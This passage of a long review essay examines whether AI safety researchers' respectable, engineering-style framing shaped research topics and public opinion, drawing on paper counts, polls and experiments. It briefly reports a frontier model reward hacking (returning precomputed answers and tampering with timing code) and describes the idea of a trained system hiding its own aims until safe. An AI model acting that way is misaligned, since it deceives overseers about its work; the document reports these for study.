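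Anyone who suspected OpenAI's motives in 2019 could suspect Anthropic's for the same reason, since Anthropic had filed to go public a month earlier. But OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, whereas six weeks is a long delay for a company in a close race. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

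## Whether these choices distorted research priorities

Anthropic limited AI development in 2026 by delaying a training run. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had left out the subject of such limits ten years earlier, and safety researchers might have studied it sooner if they had cared less about sounding like engineers.

Early safety researchers' caution distorted research only if some of them chose topics for sounding respectable and more useful topics had too few researchers as a result. A researcher who studied how to keep a robot from knocking over vases because she thought this was the fastest way to make progress doesn't count, even if she was wrong. A useful topic can also lack researchers for other reasons, such as nobody knowing how to start on it.

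### What researchers studied

At CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups scientific papers by their citations. They found eight groups with a lot of safety research, containing 15,197 papers in all:

- 6,154 were in groups on robustness, which is about systems that usually work but fail in certain conditions;
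- 5,004 were in groups on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model;
- 4,039 were in groups on reward learning, in which a system works out what people want instead of following a fixed formula.

Some of these papers had little to do with safety. Even so, the total was less than 1 percent of AI research.

Most of the robustness papers were about *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a system fail. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and the system labelled it an ostrich. Toner and Acharya suggest that the "perceived prestige" of this topic may have led researchers to neglect related ones. That would be a distortion of research priorities, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Adversarial examples were not among the five problems of 2016, and the two papers that introduced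 them date from 2014 and 2015. If prestige attracted people to the topic, that prestige probably came from machine learning itself and not from anything safety advocates had written.

Interest in the other two areas had its own causes. European researchers published almost as much on interpretability as Americans did, possibly because a 2016 privacy law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The most cited papers on reward learning are from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and much of the later work was meant to make robots more responsive to their users.

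"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in none of the eight groups. The map placed it among works on the future of AI, where it was the second most cited, behind Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its authors had wanted to turn philosophical worries into technical problems, but its closest links were still to the philosophical literature.

A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as AI safety. The conferences accepted 9 such papers in 2019, 31 in 2021 and 101 in 2023, and two of the three accepted 999 in 2026. The table gives totals for some of the topics.

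| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Among the five problems of 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | No |
| Training models to behave as people want | 457 | Partly |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | No |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Yes |
| Safety of several AI systems together | 45 | No |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | No |
| Policy and governance | 26 | No |

The 2016 list evidently did not determine what people studied, since the largest topic wasn't on it. Amodei told Kaufman in 2017 that he wanted more work on interpretability and adversarial examples. But the last three topics in the table together account for less than 5 percent of the papers. One of them is scheming, although a well-known theoretical paper covered it as early as 2019. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how training might produce a system with aims of its own,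 which it would hide until it was safe to act on them.

These low numbers have innocent explanations. In 2019 nobody had a model capable enough to test for scheming. People who study treaties or competition between companies mostly publish outside machine-learning conferences.

The peer-reviewed literature shows a similar pattern. *AI Safety for Everyone* sorts 383 papers by the kind of risk they address. The largest group deals with noisy data and outliers. Two of the 2016 problems, unsafe exploration and changing conditions, rank fifth and seventh of the eight groups. The smallest group includes research on whether an AI would let people correct it, which is much closer to Bostrom's subject. However, the search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favours papers on robustness.

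#### People and money

Staff counts show more clearly that governance work grew late. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical safety and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 the figures were 600 and 500. These are rough estimates based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The figures for earlier years are less reliable, because the method assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now.

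The founding dates are more reliable. The Centre for the Governance of AI was founded in 2018 and CSET in 2019, so some people were studying governance well before ChatGPT. But 20 of the 45 non-technical organisations listed were founded in 2023 or later, including Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign for limits on AI development.

In the conference count, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 acknowledge the Future of Life Institute. If funders had steered the field towards respectable topics, Open Philanthropy would have had the most influence. But only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations or funders on the list, and the share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Acknowledgements also don't show how large a grant was or which proposals a funder turned down.

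Most safety research therefore came from people outside the small circle that had worried about sounding like hype. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which defines safety much more broadly, finds the same spread across countries. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety* reports that output grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India between 2019 and 2024. The wording that researchers in California and Oxford chose probably explains little of this.

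### What one author said about his audience

These counts don't show why researchers chose their topics. A researcher may study robustness because it is prestigious, because a company will pay for it, or because it is easy to measure, and the paper will look the same whatever the reason.

Dan Hendrycks wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) with three colleagues. In a later post, he and a co-author say they wrote the paper for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This credibility strategy, described by an author himself, seems to have affected the reasons given in the paper more than its choice of topics, because the later post covers many of the same areas "and a few more" and refers readers to the paper for project ideas. An academic could have taken up one of these projects without learning why Hendrycks and his colleagues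 wanted it done.

The post also shows how an audience's tastes can affect research itself. Hendrycks and the co-author expected work on making AI honest to attract more people soon, because the idea was "a very easy sell to the ML community". They also report the objection that machine ethics research will intimidate technical researchers by linking alignment with ethics, and that it would be better to talk about people's preferences for particular tasks. Anyone who took this advice would have chosen a topic partly for its effect on colleagues.

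Meanwhile, only a handful of people were studying how to stop AI systems from acquiring more power than they need, a problem central to Bostrom's argument. But the post mentions another obstacle to that work, since systems averse to power might be worth less to companies and armies.

### Testing the framing against real failures

Researchers who used the engineering framing said it would help with systems that people were actually building. Raji and Dobbe (2024), both then at the AI Now Institute, tested this claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* by comparing three of the five problems with real cases.

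For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars because Uber and Tesla were both collecting data on public roads to improve their software. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior after drives but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

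In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot had a fatal crash in Florida because the system could not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken control but didn't, and investigators found that he relied too heavily on Autopilot and didn't understand its limits.

The crashes don't fit the definition very well. Amodei and colleagues were thinking of a system that tries something risky to learn from it, and neither car was doing that. Both failed to recognise something on the road, which is closer to distributional shift. But both definitions cover only the software, not managers who don't check on their operators.

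Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed customers' private viewing records, and some customers sued. The cleaning robot breaks a vase because its designer forgot to mention the vase, but a company may know that its product harms people and carry on because those people have little power over it. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that protection. They add that making a model can cause harm before anybody uses it, through poorly paid labelling work, the collection of images of people's faces and heavy use of electricity.

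Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted badly. When regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre gave up on Watson before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. (It had broken with IBM by 2017, and Raji and Dobbe date the drug to 2018, so the drug can't be the reason.)

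These cases show that the vocabulary of 2016 is incomplete, but not that it led anyone to work on the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues had said that research on AI's wider social effects had "both urgency and great promise". If Raji and Dobbe are right, the engineering framing drew too little on engineering practice. Crash investigators examine machines, but they also examine management, training and rules, which the example of a robot alone in an office leaves out.

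### The charge that researchers neglected governance

Critics who worry about extinction have made a similar complaint. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it would help to prevent extinction and another for how neglected it was. He describes the scores as entirely subjective. The table shows eight of the areas, and a higher neglect score means that an area had too few researchers.

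| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
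| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The two areas with the lowest marks for helpfulness are both close to the 2016 list. Critch marked them low because companies need robustness and a good model of customers' preferences to sell their products, so they will pay for this research anyway. Progress in these areas also speeds up the release of more powerful systems, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules.

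Critch thought researchers should anticipate what governments will want from AI companies in 10 to 30 years and show that it is possible. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic if meeting it would take another ten years of research, but this is much harder once somebody has published a method. For example, he thought people would need *computational social choice*, the study of how algorithms can help groups make decisions, to hold large numbers of AI systems to account.

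About half of his motivation for writing was concern that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI. Even if every system does what its owner wants, many systems with different owners may together cause a disaster that no owner intended. The cleaning robot story has the same limitation, since it has only one robot and one designer.

However, fear of sounding like hype can't explain why safety researchers passed over the areas that Critch thought most useful. Accountability, fairness and group decisions were respectable topics that researchers could study without mentioning superintelligence. Critch attributes the attention that robustness received to "myopic commercial incentives". His view of side effects is also close to Raji and Dobbe's. He thought most research on side effects was about accidents, when harm to outsiders was more important and harder to prevent.

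#### Slowing down

Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing the idea of slowing AI down, usually without much thought. She wrote that they considered coordinating large numbers of people hopelessly ambitious, although they had been willing to try to build a machine that could remake the world.

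Many of them also thought that anyone who slowed down would lose to a less careful rival. Grace used a simple game to show that this doesn't always follow. Two sides each start with ten units, and building AI uses up one. If only one side builds, it takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both sides lose their ten. The table shows what one side can expect to gain or lose.

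| | The rival builds | The rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

If the rival refrains, building uses one unit and has an even chance of winning or losing ten, for an average loss of one, so refraining is better. If the rival builds, refraining loses ten units whether or not there is a disaster, while building loses an average of only 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6. Each side should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and both do best if neither builds.

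With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a side should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that competition between developers was worth studying and that racing is not always the right response.

Grace collected many reasons why people had avoided the subject of slowing down AI, some of which concerned AI researchers' opinions. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected a campaign for regulation to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace also noticed what seemed to be a "quasi-taboo". She thought people winced at the phrase "slow down AI" and considered the idea only under other names, though she said this might be unfair.

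Other reasons had nothing to do with reputation. Some people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, some found the research too interesting to oppose, and some thought regulators would be too ignorant to help. Grace mentions neither hype nor the 2016 paper. Her account is good evidence that concern for AI researchers' opinions kept some safety advocates away from a useful subject, but these advocates feared making enemies rather than seeming to exaggerate.

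Grace thought these fears were overdone. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and the Uber drivers she talked to had no trouble with the idea.

### What became of the 2016 problems

Respectable topics can also be useful, as later work on two of the 2016 problems showed. In 2017 Amodei's group at OpenAI published a method for cases where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. A person watches two short clips of a system at work and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, so the person needs to judge clips only when the prediction is uncertain. This partly addressed the problem of scalable oversight. Companies later used the same approach to train ChatGPT and other language models to follow instructions.

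In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave a reason for this work that didn't depend on its reputation. He said that researchers had concentrated on prediction and action in tasks with simple goals, such as winning at Go, and that if AGI arrived while people were still new to specifying complicated goals, they might make a serious mistake. Kaufman asked why this needed altruists, since companies also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that the research would be more useful in the long run than the short run, so companies would do too little of it. He added that the field had more promising directions than researchers, so people largely explored whatever they happened to find interesting.

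Critch could cite the same success as evidence for his own view. Human feedback helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, and this sped up the race he feared.

Reward hacking now happens in leading models. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and tampered with the software's timing. This is the same fault as in the robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. But when METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no. Misunderstanding therefore does not fully explain the behaviour, and research on reward hacking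 has begun to overlap with research on deception, a topic missing from the 2016 list.

### MIRI as a comparison

MIRI might seem to show what happened to researchers who did not adopt the engineering framing. Since 2013 it had concentrated on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level".

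But MIRI did not keep to theory. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), by August 2016 it was also planning research on machine-learning systems. MIRI (2024) describes its main research from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy". Nate Soares, then its director, said in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI (2020) named two pieces of theory as its most interesting published work that year. So MIRI's best-known admission of failure is not evidence that theory was the wrong choice.

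At least one organisation, MIRI, could raise millions while talking openly about extinction. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it had expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million that year, and it felt financially secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

By 2024 MIRI believed that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It directly criticized the field's priorities, writing that most researchers were working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". But MIRI had worked on those difficulties for years without success, so researchers who chose easier problems may not have sacrificed much progress.

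One reader of the 2024 update concluded instead that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Nobody can infer much from the failure of so few people. If a larger group might have succeeded, it mattered that agent foundations attracted so little interest outside MIRI. Critch thought about half the world's progress in this area happened at MIRI, and the conference count included only 27 papers on it in eight years.

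MIRI also came late to governance. Until 2023 it mostly did technical research and addressed technical people, because it had more hope of a technical solution than of an international agreement. It changed its priorities after ChatGPT, when politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. A wish to sound respectable is a poor explanation for the delay, since MIRI had never hidden its belief that AI might kill everyone. Other researchers may also have stayed away from governance because they doubted that governments would act.

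### Near-term against long-term

Some researchers thought the harm came from dividing the subject into near-term and long-term risks. In 2018 Seth Baum described two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", and argued that their dispute over which risks deserved attention was a distraction. He thought the more important division was between people who developed AI for its intellectual interest and people who wanted it to benefit society. He also thought technical research, policy and better professional norms could all help with both near-term and long-term risks. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also called the near-term/long-term division a mistake, and asked for more attention to the connections between the two kinds of risk.

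Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone explained in 2020 that the labels cause confusion because people use them to answer four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answers can vary independently. For example, a government might use today's facial recognition to keep itself in power for generations. The technology would be ordinary but its effect extreme and lasting, so neither label fits.

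Among the critics of the 2016 list, Critch feared extinction, while Raji and Dobbe were concerned with privacy, labour and badly supervised cars. But all three wanted researchers to pay more attention to accountability and to the people whom AI systems affect without their consent. A researcher who read only one side could easily have missed this overlap.

*AI Safety for Everyone* also treats the division as too simple, because concepts such as robustness and human ability to correct a system apply to both present and future AI. But it makes the opposite complaint about priorities, that talk of extinction has overshadowed decades of practical engineering. Both complaints can be true, because one is about what researchers publish and the other about how people describe the field. However, the paper's survey of 383 papers can't settle how much attention extinction received, because it left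 out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing.

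## Whether these choices distorted public understanding

Most people never read a machine-learning paper or a post on LessWrong. They heard about AI from newspapers, films and famous people such as Elon Musk, so researchers' careful wording could mislead them only if it reached them through these sources.

Experts who understated their worries may have falsely reassured the public, in which case we would expect the public to be calmer than the experts. Or exaggerated warnings may have taught people to distrust all warnings, and we would then expect concern to fall when the predicted disasters don't happen.

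### What newspapers conveyed

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied thirty years of the *New York Times*. They started with more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They judged whether it was really about AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list that included better healthcare and losing control of AI. (Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which inspired some of the categories.)

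Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as mentioning a topic if even one worker marked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. That loss was too large for fears the newspaper seldom mentioned, such as loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years.

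Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, and many of the recent ones referred to earlier disappointments. Hopes for AI in healthcare grew, and the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

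A regular reader in 2015 would therefore have seen much more good news than bad about AI, but safety researchers' cautious wording clearly hadn't kept the fear of losing control of it out of the newspaper. The examples Fast and Horvitz quote include the 2009 article about the AAAI panel, whose members had wanted to calm people down, and one about the worries of Musk and Stephen Hawking. The articles they studied end just before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so they can't show whether its cleaning-robot example made later coverage milder.

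One newspaper is a narrow sample, so Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found the same upward trend, although Reddit's users aren't typical of the public either.

Later coverage both amplified and criticized warnings about existential risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines for the claim that alarmist coverage often discusses existential risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article in which critics said such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Nature* objected that the warnings drew attention away from present risks, while the objection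 in the *Post* was that they were hypothetical. Both passages express distrust of the warnings, but neither objects that earlier warnings had failed.

Films may have shaped public understanding of AI more than newspapers did. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly thought that the dominant public stories about AI came from science fiction, not from the state of the technology. Safety researchers had little influence over those stories, but chose their words carefully partly because of them.

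### What the public believed

In 2015 Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence. Most were not too worried or not worried at all. The university published the result with a comment from Richard Scherl, a computer scientist there who specialised in machine reasoning. He told anyone concerned to remember the "huge gap" between what machines could do and human-level intelligence. If the public was falsely reassured in those years, the reassurance came openly from sceptics like Scherl and Andrew Ng, and safety researchers could at most be blamed for not contradicting them loudly enough.

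Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much fuller survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028, which was close to Shane Legg's forecast.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected a much longer wait, though they were asked about a more demanding standard. So although experts had for years declined to name a date or named distant ones, Americans were not persuaded that such machines were far off. The 54 percent figure is somewhat suspect, because Zhang and Dafoe thought respondents to another of their questions had drifted towards the middle of the scale, and 54 percent is close to the middle. But a 2017 pilot survey, which asked about AI as capable as an average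 person, produced a similar figure of 44 percent by 2027.

Thirty-four percent of Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Only 26 percent expected it to be good. The experts surveyed in 2016 were more hopeful. On average, they gave an extremely good outcome a 27 percent probability and an extremely bad one 9 percent.

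Yet when the same Americans compared 15 global risks over the next ten years, they placed AI among the less likely and less damaging. They may have expected the harm to come later, or never connected the two questions. They also rated an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity as less important than AI systems that act against their users' values and might physically hurt people. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents discounted the larger disaster because they thought it less likely.

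Most respondents who were asked about Google Search, Facebook's photo tagging and Netflix's recommendations thought they did not use AI. This is a problem for the engineering framing, which relied on examples from present technology. A machine-learning researcher could see that a recommendation system and a future superintelligence might have the same fault, but someone who thinks AI means robots would need the connection explained.

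#### Experts and the public since 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups' views. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults for the public sample in August 2024. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Fifty-one percent of the public felt more concerned than excited, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

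Pew found that the public was more worried about AI than experts were, the opposite of what we would expect if experts had made the public complacent. But Pew's experts were AI professionals in general, and safety researchers would be a better comparison. Even a very worried public may not be worried about the same things as safety researchers.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that respondents knew little about AI but were widely pessimistic about its effect on work. In an American poll by Public First, 44 percent of respondents did not know that leading AI laboratories aimed to build a superintelligence, and only 23 percent thought trying to build one was a good idea.

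That 44 percent is the best sign of a gap in public understanding. Researchers who avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" may have contributed to it, since someone who heard only about reliable systems would not have learned what the companies hoped to build. But the companies had been announcing their ambitions for years, and people who missed those announcements probably would not have heard about a franker research paper either.

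The public also disagrees about when AI will reach human level. Fifty-five percent of the Americans in the Public First poll expected it to happen by the end of the 2030s. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that many people in Sweden thought it was more than twenty years away.

### Whether concern followed the warnings

Monmouth University (2023) repeated its question about human existence after eight years and found that worry had risen from 44 to 55 percent. AI Impacts dates this poll to January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement. A majority of Americans were therefore already worried about human survival before the field's most prominent people issued these warnings. Sixty percent had already heard of ChatGPT or something like it.

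With only two polls eight years apart, nobody can tell when the change happened. People may also have understood the question differently each time. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls AI "a varied and shifting concept", and respondents may have pictured a robot in 2015 and a chatbot in 2023.

Pew has asked a more general question every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

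| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all the overall increase came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and the loudest warnings reached the public at about the same time, so these figures can't separate their effects. The later years are more informative. Total concern hardly changed, even though "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025 and MIRI had by then given up diplomacy. Younger adults became much more worried, while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried.

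Public worry about AI is more likely to come from fear of job losses than from fear of extinction. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 64 to 71 percent among all adults and from 61 to 73 percent among those under 30.

Online searches also suggest that warnings had limited reach. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's summit on AI safety in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can worry about extinction without searching for it, however. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 Americans, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that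 AI would end the human race, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that ChatGPT made people interested in AI and brought in investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. This account fits the Monmouth and Pew figures and resembles Bart Selman's and Geoffrey Hinton's accounts of why experts changed their minds. If it is right, safety researchers' vocabulary in the 2010s made little difference to how worried the public eventually became.

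### What happens when people read a warning

Several researchers have run experiments to find out how warnings affect the people who read them, which polls can't show. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The great majority of the 10,800 total participants were American, and the rest were British.

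Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of writing the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

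The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop is consistent with the distraction complaint, but it narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

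The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked significant by chance. Their results are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That was always the more serious form of the complaint, because ministers have limited time and attention to one risk can leave less for another.

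#### Near dates and distant ones

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether naming a date makes a warning more effective. In March 2024 they told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, and gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that closer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs or more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

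Only the distant forecast, for 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. This gives some support to the researchers who feared that a near date would lose them their audience. However, the forecasts were about jobs, not survival, and none of them changed what people wanted the government to do. A researcher who tried to win over the public by not naming a date may have gained very little.

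#### Whether extreme warnings repel people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

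They explain this with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. They also consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion about nuclear war. They answer that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

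This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. It therefore can't show that warnings of extinction repel anyone. A message can also rank first without leading people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the problem as political.

People who hear the whole argument may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while a fifth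 of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on the topic of the end of the world, and half of them already thought that outcome at least as likely as not. There was also no comparison group, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. Still, the result counts against the idea that blunt claims put newcomers off, and Nate Soares could fairly cite it to support his view that candour works. It also suggests that early safety researchers were right to expect more resistance from experts than from anyone else.

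Small differences in wording seem to matter less than either side assumed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after they read passages about AI, some of which described it in human terms. This language had little or no immediate effect on their views, including on whether people might lose control of AI. Zhang and Dafoe found something similar in 2018, when a message about AI's threat to humanity, with a quotation from Hawking, did not measurably change participants' policy preferences.

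### Crying wolf

Scott Alexander's review of *Human Compatible* is partly about what is lost when AI risk is presented respectably. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Stuart Russell's book and nodding along without ever becoming alarmed. He attributes this to the order of Russell's argument. Russell starts with problems that readers have already heard about, such as deepfakes, biased algorithms and social media that radicalises people. He explains that these systems do what people told them to do rather than what people wanted, then says that future systems will have the same problem on a larger scale. The book includes all the strange scenarios, but readers already agree with Russell by the time they reach them.

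Alexander admired this but was uneasy, because he thought several of the present alarms were weak. Deepfakes had been around for a couple of years and, in his view, had done little beyond letting teenagers make pornography. Studies had failed to show that social media drove people to right-wing populism. Alexander wrote that only a careful reader would notice that Russell knew most of the objections. He compared the danger to the way people on the right dismiss global warming by saying, wrongly in his view, that climatologists once worried about global cooling. He worried that people in 2040 might similarly say that AI scientists used to panic about deepfakes, and that they might have a point.

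Alexander argued that a claim about present AI systems can be harder to defend than one about superintelligence, because people can check it. Runaway warming might boil the world in a century, but a forecast of 75 degrees in San Francisco tomorrow is wrong if the temperature is heading for 59. Safety researchers had followed the usual advice about credibility and assumed that modest claims about present systems were safe and claims about superintelligence were risky.

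He then argued against himself, writing that society doesn't punish people for being wrong. He listed some who had kept their standing, including those who said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concluded that Russell's approach was "probably" a brilliant strategy with no downsides, though it still gave him an "ick" feeling.

In the first comment under the review, Zack Davis told Alexander to listen to that feeling. Alexander had treated honesty as a way to be believed later. Davis replied that other people also need accurate information to make their own decisions. If you give them the evidence that convinced you, they can combine it with everything else they know. An argument chosen for its effect deprives them of that evidence, even if it never hurts your reputation.

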